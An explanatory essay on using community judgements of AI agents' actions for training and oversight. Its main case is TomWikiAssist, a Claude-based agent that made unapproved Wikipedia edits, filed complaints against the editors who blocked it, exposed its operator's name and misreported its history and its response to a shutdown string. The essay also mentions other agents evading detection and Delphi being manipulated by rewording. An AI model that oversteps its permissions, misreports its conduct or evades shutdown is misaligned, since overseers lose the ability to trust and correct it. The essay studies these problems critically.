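# Community Verdicts on AI Agents' Actions as a Signal for Training and Oversight

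## What it means for a community to judge an agent's action

A community verdict on an AI agent is a group's judgement of whether a specific action the agent took was acceptable. An agent here is an AI system that uses tools to act, for example by sending messages, editing pages, buying things or running code. Agents now work in many places where no written rule covers what they end up doing. One proposal is to let the people who live with the results judge particular actions afterwards, and to use the accumulated judgements to train or restrain agents. The proposal is modelled on the common law, which English and American judges built up by deciding one dispute after another.

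No one has reported building a complete system of this kind, but online communities have already started ruling on agents because agents showed up and someone had to decide how to handle them. The volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a Python plotting library, had to do this in early 2026, as did the editors of English Wikipedia in March.

### The TomWikiAssist case

In the first week of March 2026, a new account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia on AI safety and long-term forecasting. It created several articles, including "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight". *TomWikiAssist*, published in The Wikipedian, a newsletter about the site, gives the fullest account of what followed. It rates the Long Bets article a competent summary, good enough for a casual review but not for an expert one. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the prose as machine-written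 and flagged it on 6 March. According to the news site ForkLog, an editor called SecretSpectre noticed first and contacted the account, which immediately admitted it was an AI. The agent ran on Claude, Anthropic's language model, through OpenClaw, software that lets a model act on its own.

An editor named Lebleu, who goes by Chaotic Enby on the site, then blocked the account on procedural grounds. Wikipedia allows bots only after the community has approved them, and nobody had sought approval for this one. A November 2025 guideline, which Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, also told editors not to use language models to generate new articles from scratch. But the block was based on the bot rule, so the editors never had to decide whether the articles were any good.

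Some days later Lebleu returned to the account's talk page, the one place where a blocked user can normally still write, and asked what the agent was for. It answered at length and named the man it said was its operator. Another editor then posted a string of characters meant to shut the agent down by triggering the safety features of Claude-based systems. An editor had tried this once before the block, and according to The Wikipedian the agent had then gone quiet. This time it posted a complaint headed "Conduct concerns", citing Wikipedia's policies on civility, harassment and personal attacks. It complained that an editor had called it a "clanker", that the string was interference with a contributor, and that the requests for its operator's identity were an attack on a private person. An administrator then took away its access to the talk page as well.

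TomWikiAssist took its protest to a blog post of 12 March, *The Interrogation* (2026). It called the block "fair", since it had edited at scale without approval, but objected that the questioning had barely touched on the edits and had focused on who ran the account and whether the agent had chosen its own subjects. It is unclear how much of the protest was the agent's own. The operator, Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of a financial firm, conceded that he "might have suggested" writing about the episode, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026), which drew on his interview with 404 Media.

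Meanwhile, editors were arguing about agents in general in a discussion thread that had opened in mid-February and drew more than 36 participants. Some said the old rule against "bot-like editing" already covered agents. Others replied that the rule was aimed at fast, high-volume editing, while an agent can edit at a human pace. A few doubted that TomWikiAssist was an agent. One editor answered that this made no practical difference, because the site would have to treat a person pretending to be an agent the same way.

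On 20 March the editors adopted a broader rule. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article content, except to suggest refinements to an editor's own writing or to translate from other Wikipedias. The guideline page does not give a vote tally. Quartz reported a vote of 40 to 2, and Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, described overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. These accounts are compatible, and Wikipedia makes such decisions by consensus rather than by vote count alone.

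Pressure for the new rule was older and wider than the TomWikiAssist case, although the timing suggests a connection. Many editors had seen the November guideline as a placeholder. German Wikipedia had already passed its own ban by 208 votes to 108, in a ballot that closed on 15 February (The Decoder, *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*, 2026). 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that reports about machine-written text were overwhelming editors. Lebleu, who both proposed the rule and blocked the account, told reporters that opinion had been shifting from cautious optimism to "genuine worry", as *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026) reported in Wikipedia's community newspaper. Lebleu did have agents in mind, and warned that one could "run wild 24 hours per day", but TomWikiAssist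 was at most one case among many.

### The terms, applied to the case

The **affected community** is the people who bear the consequences of an agent's action, whether or not they use the agent. Here that means mainly the volunteers who had to find, check and clean up the articles, but also readers, who would have relied on any mistakes in them and took no part in the decision. Jacobs, by contrast, was the agent's user. He thought Wikipedia was missing important material and that the agent could do a decent job of adding it, and he told an interviewer that he "was surprised how upset some people got" (Nieman Lab, *The Weekly Wrap*, 2026).

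An **action log** is the record of what an agent saw, did and wrote during a task. Wikipedia keeps a public history of every edit, which is more than most places an agent might visit provide, but it is only part of a log. It does not include the pages the agent read, the instructions Jacobs gave or the intermediate text Claude produced before an edit. Editors asked the agent for the missing information, but its answers were a poor substitute. In the blog post, the agent left out the conduct complaint and wrote that the shutdown string does not affect its responses, although The Wikipedian reports that it fell silent after the first attempt. Elsewhere, it wrote that it had edited "for weeks" before anyone flagged it, but according to The Wikipedian's dates, it could have edited for only a few days.

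A **written specification** is a set of rules or principles set down before an agent acts. Examples include Wikipedia's bot policy, the guidelines of November and March, and the document, often called a constitution or model spec, in which a developer lays out how its model should behave. The March decision counts as a specification rather than a community verdict, even though a community made it and a vote was involved, because it applies to all future text by anyone.

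The block comes closer to a **community verdict** because it concerned one account's past actions, but it falls short because one editor imposed it under an existing rule and the wider group never voted on whether the conduct was acceptable. The editors left a more interesting case unresolved. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing a user's real identity, and the agent published its own operator's name. The people who wrote the rule had humans exposing other humans in mind, so it doesn't clearly settle whether the agent's action was a breach or, if it was, who committed it. A verdict after the fact might be worth having in cases like this.

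### How developers train models now

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then shape its behaviour, largely with human ratings and written principles. To collect ratings, developers show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use many such choices to train a **reward model**, a second model that scores answers so that the gap between two scores predicts how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other. The language model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can also have a model compare or revise answers according to written principles, which replaces much of the human rating. Anthropic calls its version of this method Constitutional AI. For agents, developers add tasks whose results a program can check,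 such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. These signals come mostly from paid raters, users and the developer's own staff, and don't regularly include the judgments of Wikipedia volunteers who clean up after an agent.

### Training and oversight

A verdict could be used as a training signal or for oversight. If it is used as a **training signal**, the developer would collect it together with the action log and adjust the model to make the kind of action people condemned less likely in future. If it is used for **oversight**, someone restricts or corrects an agent that is already at work by blocking its account, withdrawing a permission, reversing what it did or requiring a person to approve the next step.

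Wikipedia's block served only as oversight. It stopped one account but did not change Claude, so anyone could have started another agent on the same model the next morning. The shutdown string shows how fragile such control can be when the operator does not cooperate. The Wikipedian reports that the editor whom the agent had accused checked the public record of changes to the agent's code and found evidence that the operator had altered it between the two attempts. Training would affect every agent that runs on the new version of the model. But only the developer can do it, and it takes time and many verdicts, since a single verdict gives little information about the next situation.

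Mistakes are also harder to correct in training than in oversight. An administrator who blocks the wrong account can lift the block the same day. A mistaken verdict in a training set is mixed in with thousands of others, and its effect may appear in a situation unrelated to the original dispute, where no one will think to trace it back. This seems a good reason to require stronger evidence and wider agreement before training on a verdict than before using it to pause an agent. Under some proposals, the AI company would handle both uses itself, through something like an internal court.

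### Neighbours of the verdict

A community's verdict differs from the feedback developers already collect mainly in who gives it and what it is about. A thumbs-up, which Jacobs might well have given TomWikiAssist, comes from the user, usually right after an answer and without seeing how it affected anyone else.

In an expert audit, specialists check a system against a standard, often across many test cases. They can find faults that a lay panel would miss, such as a citation that does not support its sentence. But expertise in AI gives nobody special authority to decide whether volunteers should have to put up with an unapproved contributor.

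Like a community verdict, a court judgment comes from people deciding a particular case after the fact, and the whole proposal borrows from it. But a court has jurisdiction, fixed procedures, a right of appeal and the state's power to enforce its decisions, and it judges people and companies that the law can hold responsible. A community verdict has only the force that someone agrees to give it. Wikipedia's editors control their own site, so their decision took effect there at once, but they had no power over Jacobs or Anthropic.

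### From a case to its use

For verdicts to guide agents regularly, six things have to work in sequence. The Wikipedia affair touched on each of them, mostly by improvisation.

1. **The case.** Someone must notice an action and put it forward. TomWikiAssist came to judgement because it wrote in a recognisable style and then admitted what it was. Other agents are less obliging. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, announced that OpenAI agents had attempted unapproved edits earlier in the year and had tried to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other sites, as Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reported.
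2. **The evidence.** The judges need the action log, or as much of it as exists. The March guideline contains a small rule of evidence of its own: stylistic signs alone do not justify sanctions against an editor, because some people simply write like a language model.
3. **The judges.** Somebody has to decide who sits. On Wikipedia it was whoever turned up, and Lebleu blocked the account, questioned the agent and proposed the new rule. Legal systems generally keep such roles apart.
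4. **The verdict.** The group has to get from many opinions to one answer, and to decide whether to record its reasons and its dissent.
5. **The extension to new cases.** On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and routed its traffic through home internet connections. Was it the same case as TomWikiAssist, or a worse one? A past verdict that people use to decide a new, similar case is a **precedent**, and it is binding if the new decision must follow it. Editors blocked HermeneuticMind too, though a shared rule against unapproved bots would explain that without any precedent.
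6. **The use.** The verdict goes to a developer as training data, or to whoever can restrict the agent, or to both.

Researchers have tested these parts separately but never together as one system. Psychologists have studied how juries reach verdicts on people. Computer scientists have trained models to predict how Reddit users judge one another's quarrels, and have given language models past decisions to reason from. Most of that work concerns people's conduct, chatbot answers or forum comments, and its results may not apply to an agent that edits an encyclopedia. Verdicts on agents' actions are few and recent, and nobody has reported training a model on those that communities reached in 2026.

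## Rules written in advance compared with judgement afterwards

The editors who banned Wikipedia users from revealing one another's identities had not imagined an agent that would name its own operator. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought gaps like this were unavoidable. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025), which compares judges with AI models, quotes the two handicaps Hart saw in any attempt to regulate the future, "our relative ignorance of fact" and "our relative indeterminacy of aim". People who write rules don't know which situations will come up, and they haven't decided what they want in situations they have never considered.

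Hart's best-known example, which Caputo retells in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), is a town rule against taking a vehicle into the park. The rule plainly covers a car. Whether it covers a bicycle or a pram is less clear, and few people would want it to stop an ambulance responding to a heart attack. The council could add definitions and exceptions, but their wording would have uncertain edges too. Hart called this the open texture of language. A word has a settled core, where an official should simply apply it, and a fringe, where the official has to choose by considering the rule's purpose. If the council was worried about speed, the official might ban bicycles but allow tricycles. Similarly, it became unclear whether Wikipedia's old rule against "bot-like editing" applied to agents when they began to edit at a human pace.

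The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield made a parallel argument about AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't specify what the parties should do in every circumstance, usually because nobody foresaw some of them or because writing them all down would cost too much. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that the objective a designer gives an AI system is incomplete in the same way. For example, a robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room knocks over a vase in its path because the reward doesn't account for the vase. A human mover whose contract also didn't mention the vase would walk around it, because custom and law supply the missing terms and the mover knows them.

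Today's language models have learned much of that custom from text, and most would probably spare the vase. They are more likely to lack local terms, such as what the volunteers on a particular project will tolerate. A community verdict could supply those terms, but only after the damage has been done.

### How the common law fills the gaps

Edward Levi's *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1948) describes how judges reason from case to case. A judge notices a similarity between a decided case and a new one, states the rule implicit in the old case, and applies it to the new one. The rule can change each time. Levi's main example was when makers of a faulty product owed damages to someone who had not bought it from them. In the nineteenth century they usually owed nothing unless the product was dangerous in itself. Courts applied this exception to a loaded gun and a mislabelled poison,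 and later to a coffee urn, but not to a carriage, a lamp or part of a circular saw. By 1916, when New York's highest court had to classify a car with a bad wheel, these distinctions no longer made much sense. The court replaced them with a broader rule covering anything that is dangerous if made carelessly.

New York's courts took 64 years to get from the poison case to the car case. A method that slow would suit agents poorly, because the models behind them change every few months. But agents also produce disputes much faster than the products in those cases did, so a body of verdicts could grow more quickly if people had time to judge them.

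Hart thought of cases as filling in the meaning of rules. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, went further and put the cases first. His reason was partly political. People who will never agree about justice can often agree about what should happen in one dispute, and he called the results "incompletely theorized agreements". Two Wikipedia editors might agree that an agent was wrong to publish its operator's name, even if one thinks so because privacy is a right and the other because exposure frightens contributors away.

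It is hard to know what a case stands for. Hart described a father who takes off his hat in church to show his son how to behave. The boy can't tell from the act alone which parts of it to copy. Sunstein conceded a version of this point: any two cases are alike and different in endless ways, so reasoning by analogy needs an account of which similarities matter, which analogy alone can't supply. Caputo reports that Sunstein still thought general principles did worse. His example was *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision in which the US Supreme Court allowed a state to sterilise a woman against her will. Justice Holmes drew an analogy in his opinion, but Sunstein thought the decision really rested on a sweeping idea of public welfare, which Holmes never tested against narrower principles that explained the earlier cases equally well.

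If a panel marks a log of two hundred steps "unacceptable" without giving reasons, the verdict doesn't show a model trained on it which steps the panel objected to. Reasons help, but panel members are less likely to agree on a reason the more general it is.

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a different argument for judging cases. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he observed that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, and that the people who have it could never pass it all on to a central planner. He later argued that judge-made law similarly draws on practices that people already follow and that no legislator could list. The maintainers of a software project may, for instance, leave easy bugs unfixed so that newcomers can learn by fixing them. A developer writing rules for every project an agent might visit is unlikely to know this, and an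 agent that tries to help by fixing all the bugs will do damage that only the maintainers can see. But in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973), Hayek accepted that judge-made law can reach a dead end or reflect the outlook of the class that judges come from, and that a legislature must then correct it.

### The cost of drafting and the cost of judging

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the choice between rules and standards as a matter of timing and cost. In his terms, a rule's content is set before anyone acts, as with a speed limit. A standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", gets its content afterwards, when a judge applies it to what someone did. Rules usually cost more to create, but standards usually cost more to use, because people have to guess what a standard requires when deciding how to act, and a judge then has to work it out again.

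Ignoring everything else, a rule is therefore cheaper when

*n × s > d*

where *n* is the number of acts it will govern, *s* is the saving per act from having a rule and not a standard, and *d* is the extra cost of drafting the rule. Suppose that drafting costs an extra $180,000 and that the rule saves $45 each time. (The figures are invented for illustration.) The two methods cost the same at 180,000 ÷ 45 = 4,000 acts. With fewer acts than that the standard is cheaper, and with more the rule is.

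Agents act millions of times. If someone had to judge every act afresh, a rule that cost $180,000 to draft would save $45 million in judging over a million acts. But if a verdict also settles later cases like it, the cost of judging depends on the number of verdicts, and following a past verdict may cost no more than following a rule. If each verdict settles 250 acts, a million acts need 4,000 verdicts, which is the break-even point again. If each settles 1,000, judging costs $45,000, a quarter of the price of drafting the rule. The economics of community verdicts therefore depend heavily on how many acts each one settles, but a mistake in a verdict that settles many acts also affects many acts. Researchers have begun to test whether language models apply past verdicts reliably.

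A saving of $45 per act is plausible if a person would otherwise have to ask a lawyer, but a model can consider a vague standard for a fraction of a cent. If the saving falls to 4.5 cents, the break-even point rises to four million acts. However, models can also help to write detailed rules, which reduces *d* and so lowers the break-even point. As Kaplow pointed out, how detailed a law is and when it gets its content are separate questions. The common complaint that rules are crude therefore applies to simple rules, not to every rule written in advance. A long enough rule could draw as many distinctions as a court does, if the drafter could think of them.

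Kaplow's other point also favours rules. People are more likely to obey the law when they can easily find out what it requires before they act. An agent can read a written specification before every step, whereas the community reaches its verdict only after the agent has acted.

### Waiting for harm

A similar choice arises over enforcement. A government can check an activity beforehand, or it can wait and make people pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which appeared in a law journal in 1984, identified four things that bear on the choice:

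- **Who knows the risks.** Liability works well when the people running an activity understand its dangers better than a regulator would. With agents that knowledge is scattered. The operator knows the task, the developer knows how the model tends to fail, and the affected community knows what counts as damage.
- **Whether they can pay.** Someone who can't pay for the full harm has too little reason to prevent it. An agent owns nothing, and its operator may be a hobbyist.
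- **Whether they might escape a claim.** The suspected agent HermeneuticMind, which sent its traffic through home internet connections, shows how hard it can be to find anyone to hold responsible.
- **What the system costs to run.** This is where waiting has its clearest advantage.

*A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) gives a numerical example of that advantage. Restaurants can spend $2,000 on sprinklers to cut the long-run chance of a fire from 4% to 1%, and a fire does $100,000 of harm. Inspecting every restaurant costs $500 each. A court investigates only after a fire, and if the threat of damages has led every restaurant to install sprinklers, only 1% of them have a fire. If each court investigation also costs $500, the expected cost is $5 per restaurant. Inspecting restaurants at random reduces the difference in cost but doesn't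 eliminate it, because sprinklers reduce the number of lawsuits but not the number of inspections.

The threat works because a restaurant without sprinklers faces expected damages of $4,000, twice the price of the system. Shavell assumes the owner can pay. An owner with only $30,000 to lose faces an expected loss of 4% of that, or $1,200, and so does better without sprinklers. In this example the threat fails for anyone with less than $50,000. It also fails for a rich owner if fewer than half of the victims sue. Many people who run agents would probably have too little to lose, or be sued too rarely, for the threat to work.

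Shavell's four conditions are relevant to irreversible harm, though none of them mentions it. Suppose an agent deletes the only copy of a research archive, or publishes the home address of someone in hiding. No payment can restore the archive or the secret, and if the harm is grave enough, even a large company, like the owner with $30,000, can't afford to cover it. A verdict might still improve the next version of the model, but it wouldn't help the victim. It is more sensible to control such actions in advance, for example by requiring a person's approval before an agent makes a deletion, payment or publication that can't be undone. Judgement afterwards is much better suited to an edit that any volunteer can reverse with one click.

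Inability to pay matters less if the verdict is used in training, because a developer can retrain a model that has no money. But retraining does not compensate the volunteers for their lost weekend, and it happens only if the developer is willing. Shavell notes that an accident can destroy the proof of whether someone took precautions, which would make it harder to judge an action afterwards. For agents, a complete action log would remove much of that problem, if the operator keeps one and hands it over.

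Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using regulation and liability together is generally better than using either alone, because the regulator lacks knowledge and the threat of liability is diluted. In the 2012 paper he added that obeying a regulation should not protect anyone from a finding of negligence, since it isn't worth a regulator's while to examine as many aspects of behaviour as a court does. By the same reasoning, an agent could follow its written specification exactly and still deserve a bad verdict.

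### Vivid cases, fair notice and equal treatment

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006) challenges a basic assumption of the common-law method's defenders, that a real dispute keeps a judge's reasoning realistic. Schauer thought a dispute could mislead, because a judge who makes a general rule while deciding it has one set of facts in view and will tend to treat them as typical of everything the rule will govern. Psychologists have long known that people overestimate how common something is when an example comes easily to mind. TomWikiAssist, which filed a conduct complaint against the volunteers who had caught it, is a very memorable example. Anyone generalising from it would prepare for quarrelsome agents, when most of the damage may come from quiet ones whose errors nobody notices.

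Jeffrey Rachlinski, another legal scholar, replied in the same journal that legislatures have blind spots of their own. Legislatures do respond to vivid events, as Wikipedia's editors may have done in March. Schauer's argument also has less force against a panel that decides only the case before it and announces no general rule. But it applies in another form when a developer collects thousands of such verdicts. Hart had observed that most disputes that reach a court are about cases where it is unclear how a rule applies, because nobody goes to court over the clear ones. A training set made only of disputes would be skewed in the same way, and a model could learn a lot from it about strange cases and little about ordinary good conduct. Someone has to add ordinary actions deliberately, because collecting more disputes would not correct the skew.

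An older objection to judging actions afterwards is that it gives no fair notice. Jeremy Bentham wrote in the 1790s that judges made law for the people as a man makes it for his dog, by waiting until it does something he dislikes and then beating it. Training a model on verdicts is uncomfortably similar. Whether that is an objection depends on why notice matters. One reason is that it is unfair to punish people for breaking a rule they could not have known. A developer who adjusts a model takes no money or liberty from it, and whether a model has interests that the adjustment could harm is unsettled. Another reason is that people need to plan, and this still applies because people operate the agents. An operator may lose an account or a business over conduct that no rule had forbidden. A community could meet most of the objection by treating the first verdict on a new kind of action as a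 warning to the operator, while still undoing the damage and correcting the agent. TomWikiAssist's operator had less cause for complaint, since bots were already required to get approval.

Case-by-case judgement also risks treating like cases differently. If one panel condemns an action and another excuses it, what an agent may do depends on which panel hears the case. Courts address this by following precedent, but precedent helps only if judges can tell which cases are alike, which is the gap Sunstein admitted. Written rules can also produce inconsistent results, because two officials can read the same word differently and a rule that is too broad treats unlike cases alike. Some differences are legitimate. German and English Wikipedia decided separately how to restrict machine-written text, and neither has to justify its decision to the other. A developer who trains one model on verdicts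 from both would have to record where each action took place, because otherwise the verdicts would appear to contradict each other.

### Judges, models and written principles

Caputo argues that legal theory and AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act on human values, are fundamentally the same enterprise. A judge starts from statutes and precedents, and a model starts from its training data. These often leave several answers open, so something else has to select among them. Further training on chosen examples resembles giving the judge the precedents most relevant to the case. Caputo wrote mainly about chatbots but expected the comparison to hold for agents too. The comparison is weakest on reasons, because a judge publishes an opinion that later judges can read and reject, while an adjustment to a model's internal numbers leaves nothing comparable.

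Caputo pairs Constitutional AI's written principles with the legal theory of Ronald Dworkin, the American philosopher who thought judges should look for the reading that fits past decisions and shows the law in its best moral light. The practical case for written principles is strong. Human rating requires tens of thousands of labels, while a constitution is a few pages long, and developers can change a principle without retraining raters. One model applying one text may also be more consistent than many tired people. Above all, the public can read and debate a set of principles much more easily than ten thousand verdicts, and can do so before any harm occurs.

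The principles can come from people outside the company. Anthropic gathered suggestions from about a thousand people and reduced them to 75 principles, about half of which overlapped with its own. The resulting model matched the original on performance tests and showed less bias. Anthropic's researchers also tried a single principle, roughly that the AI should do what is good for humanity. Caputo recounts that the resulting model detected harmful content better than one trained on human ratings, although more specific principles gave finer control. These results concern chatbot answers, but they are evidence that vague principles can be useful.

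The researchers acknowledged that a model told to do what is good for humanity has to get the meaning of "good" from its training data, and that nobody can easily predict what meaning it will learn. Caputo proposes adding cases. A team at the University of Washington had already begun to collect them. The team started with legal questions from a Reddit forum, asked experts which facts mattered, and had a language model write variations for members of the public to judge. Those judgements, too, were about a chatbot's answers. Nobody had trained a model on the collection when Caputo wrote the article, and he has since joined the team, so he is not a neutral source. His main criticism of the collection is that having experts choose which facts matter lets a small group decide what counts as a similar case.

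Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) were more cautious in their survey of the field, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. They wrote that AI systems could not yet make the complex value judgements that reasoning from precedent demands. That may soon change, given how fast models are improving. They also cautioned that law gets much of its authority from public, accountable institutions, and this concern will probably last longer. A company that uses the case method without anything like those institutions does not gain the legitimacy they provide.

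In *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, Caputo proposes combining the two approaches. People choose a principle, a language model generates situations in which it might apply, and the people mark the applications that match what they meant. When people who chose different principles still agree on a case, the developer has found one of Sunstein's agreements. The paper does not test the scheme, and it identifies a flaw. Language models tend to produce typical examples, so the generated cases may cluster in the settled core of a word's meaning, where people do not need guidance. Real disputes over agents would supply unusual cases from the fringe but few typical ones.

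## Reddit's Am I the Asshole forum as a source of verdicts

The largest known collection of verdicts on everyday conduct comes from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, or AITA, where people describe a conflict they were part of and ask strangers whether they behaved wrongly. Marc Beaulac started the forum in 2013 after an argument with female colleagues about the temperature of their office, and by August 2026 it had 24.5 million members. For *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (2025), Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues collected 369,161 posts and 11 million comments from it. Its members judge people's conduct rather than AI agents' actions, but the forum is the closest thing to a working system of community verdicts at scale.

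### How a thread becomes a verdict

Posters tell the story in their own words, under a title such as "AITA for not paying for my brother's graduate school?" In instructions quoted by The New Daily (2024), the forum limits posts to non-violent conflicts and asks for "both sides of the story". Anyone can reply, but a reply made directly to the post must include a label and a reason for it.

| Label | Stands for | Who is at fault | Share of final verdicts, November 2022 to April 2023 |
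|---|---|---|---|
| NTA | Not the asshole | The other party | 72% |
| YTA | You're the asshole | The poster | 16% |
| NAH | No assholes here | Nobody | 5% |
| ESH | Everyone sucks here | Both sides | 4% |
| INFO | More information needed | Undecided | 2% |

Other readers vote the replies up or down. The forum accepts the reply with the highest score as its judgement (Botzer, Gu and Weninger, *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, 2021). A bot then labels the post. The bot waited 24 hours before doing so when The Ringer described it in 2020, and later waited 18. One of the forum's rules requires posters to accept the judgement, according to Qatar Tribune's *Can democracy work on the internet*.

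The highest-scoring reply sets the verdict, and the procedure doesn't count how many people support each label. In an invented example, one YTA reply has 500 points and three NTA replies have 400, 350 and 300. The verdict is YTA, although the NTA replies have 1,050 points in total. Those 1,050 points may not come from more people than the YTA reply's 500, since a reader can vote for several replies. Readers may also vote for a reply because it is funny or well argued, whatever its label.

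### Turning threads into data

Researchers using the threads have to decide whose opinion to record. Some give each post the label of its top reply, which reflects readers' votes but reduces the thread to one label. Others count the labels on all the direct replies, which preserves the disagreement but gives a reply with 5,000 points the same weight as one that hardly anyone read.

Whether one counts replies or final labels affects how harsh the forum looks. In the data for *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (Stagkos Efstathiadis, Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2022), about 33% of replies blamed the poster, but only about 25% of posts' final labels did. The replies and posts came from different samples, so the comparison is rough. Still, one would expect a gap in this direction if the top reply alone decides the label, because a view held by a third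 of replies will lose in most threads.

Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) built the first large dataset of this kind, *SCRUPLES*, by counting the verdicts in replies. They took threads from November 2018 to April 2019 and used text-matching rules to find the verdict labels. Posters often edit their stories after reading the replies, and an edited story can give away the verdict. The researchers therefore used the original text, which a forum bot preserves in the comments, and discarded posts where they couldn't find it. The dataset has 32,766 stories and 626,714 judgements. In one story, the poster had closed the door on an insurance seller before he could speak, and all seven judges blamed the seller.

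The stories have an average of 19 judgements each, but the median is eight, which is too few to measure disagreement precisely. If six of eight people blame the poster, the share of the whole community that would do so could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 97%, even if the eight were a random sample.

### Modelling disagreement

An ordinary classifier gives each label a single probability. If it gives YTA 50%, it may be predicting with confidence that the forum will split evenly. Or it may be predicting that nearly everyone will agree, without being able to tell which way. Lourie and colleagues separated these cases by having the model predict a range of possible splits. For each label *j* the model produces a positive number α*ⱼ*, and the expected share of judges who choose that label is

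*share of label j = αⱼ ÷ (sum of all the α's)*

The size of the sum shows how sure the model is of the split. Take just two labels. The values (1, 1) and (50, 50) both give an expected share of one half. But (1, 1) treats every split as equally likely, so it implies a 22% chance that eight judges will all agree, while (50, 50) implies a chance of about 1%. In training, the researchers adjusted the model to make the observed counts, such as six YTA and two NTA, more probable. (Later researchers have gone further and modelled individual jurors.)

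The distinction would be useful for agents. If a model confidently predicts that a panel would split over an action, more votes won't resolve the disagreement, and the agent should perhaps ask before acting. If the model can't predict how a panel would vote, it makes sense to convene one.

Models of the time predicted the forum's verdicts badly. Lourie and colleagues scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect and rare labels count as much as common ones. Their best model scored 0.31, and people scored 0.49. They estimated that even a predictor that knew the true share of opinion on every story would score only about 0.71, because the most common label among a handful of judges depends partly on chance. The models did much better on a companion set of 10,000 pairs of short action descriptions, for which paid workers had picked the less ethical action in each pair. The best model scored 0.78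 on this set, and people scored 0.80. The researchers suggested that the models struggled more with following complicated stories than with basic moral judgement, though choosing between two answers is also easier than choosing among five.

Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues found a similar contrast. With the label removed, their model correctly identified whether a reply blamed the poster 86% of the time, but it correctly predicted the verdict from the post only 62% of the time. On a test set with the forum's usual mix of verdicts, always guessing that the poster was not to blame would have done better. Their model could read only the first 512 word-pieces of a post. Today's models can read far more, but small panels and divided opinion still limit how accurately any model can predict verdicts.

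The Allen Institute for AI, where Lourie and colleagues built Scruples, later used the dataset's action pairs to help train Delphi, a model that gave short answers to moral questions. The institute put Delphi online in October 2021. Users soon found that adding a pleasant phrase could change its answer, and got it to approve of genocide if it made everybody happy. The team revised the model and added warnings that it was an experiment and not a source of advice. In 2025 the researchers published a full account of Delphi in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Delphi's failures are weak evidence about AITA verdicts, because most of its training labels came from paid workers judging short descriptions. They do show that a model trained on many sensible judgements can still answer very badly when a question is worded in a way its trainers did not expect.

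### Where models and the forum disagree

Current models are trained on a great deal of Reddit text, so a model that matches a verdict may have memorised the thread. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, with 684,360 comments, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini retell each post without the forum's jargon. They then asked the same model three times whether each story came from AITA, and dropped every post for which it said yes even once. The remaining 7.2% make up the Moral Dilemma Dataset, which has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgements, about 32 per dilemma. The dataset keeps only the NTA and YTA labels, recorded as "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

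The researchers asked ten models to judge each dilemma as many times as people had, then compared the models' share of "acceptable" answers with the people's. The average gap was 25 percentage points for the best models, which were OpenAI's, and 22 points for a panel that mixed all ten. The gap was small when nearly everyone on the forum agreed, but it grew to about 34 points for the OpenAI models and 30 for the mixed panel when the forum split about evenly. The models often gave the same answer to a dilemma nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

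Part of this pattern is arithmetic. A model that always gives the majority's answer is 5 points off when 95% of people agree and 45 points off when 55% do. Asking one model the same question 32 times is also a poor substitute for asking 32 people. Russo and colleagues tried assigning the model a different age and gender each time, but this didn't beat the plain OpenAI models. Giving the model a sample of the values that people had raised in disputes on the same topic worked better, improving the match by 64%. A model that replaces a panel may give the same answer every time on exactly the cases where the community is divided.

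The people in this study had read the original posts, while the models read the retellings. An experiment in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) suggests that this difference could matter a lot. One model wrote eleven altered versions of each of 2,939 AITA posts from early 2025. Four other models then judged the originals and the altered versions, giving 129,156 verdicts on the altered versions alone. Changing a trivial detail, such as the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the range of rates at which the models contradicted themselves on unaltered posts. Retelling the story from another point of view, without the forum's jargon, changed 24.3%. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered posts and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict.

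Some changes had the opposite of the intended effect. One poster questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. Three of the four models initially blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. That sentence might reasonably count as evidence about his attitude, so this result is less troubling than the effect of changing only the point of view.

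The way the researchers asked for a verdict mattered as much as the way they told the story. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts on unaltered posts, and moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5%. When the researchers gave the models the story with no instruction to judge it, the models blamed the narrator in 9% of cases, down from 38%. The 9% is less certain because another model had to sort those free-form answers into categories. A developer who uses a model to extend a community's verdicts should still test several wordings of both the case and the question. The same may be true of human panels, which the experiment did not test.

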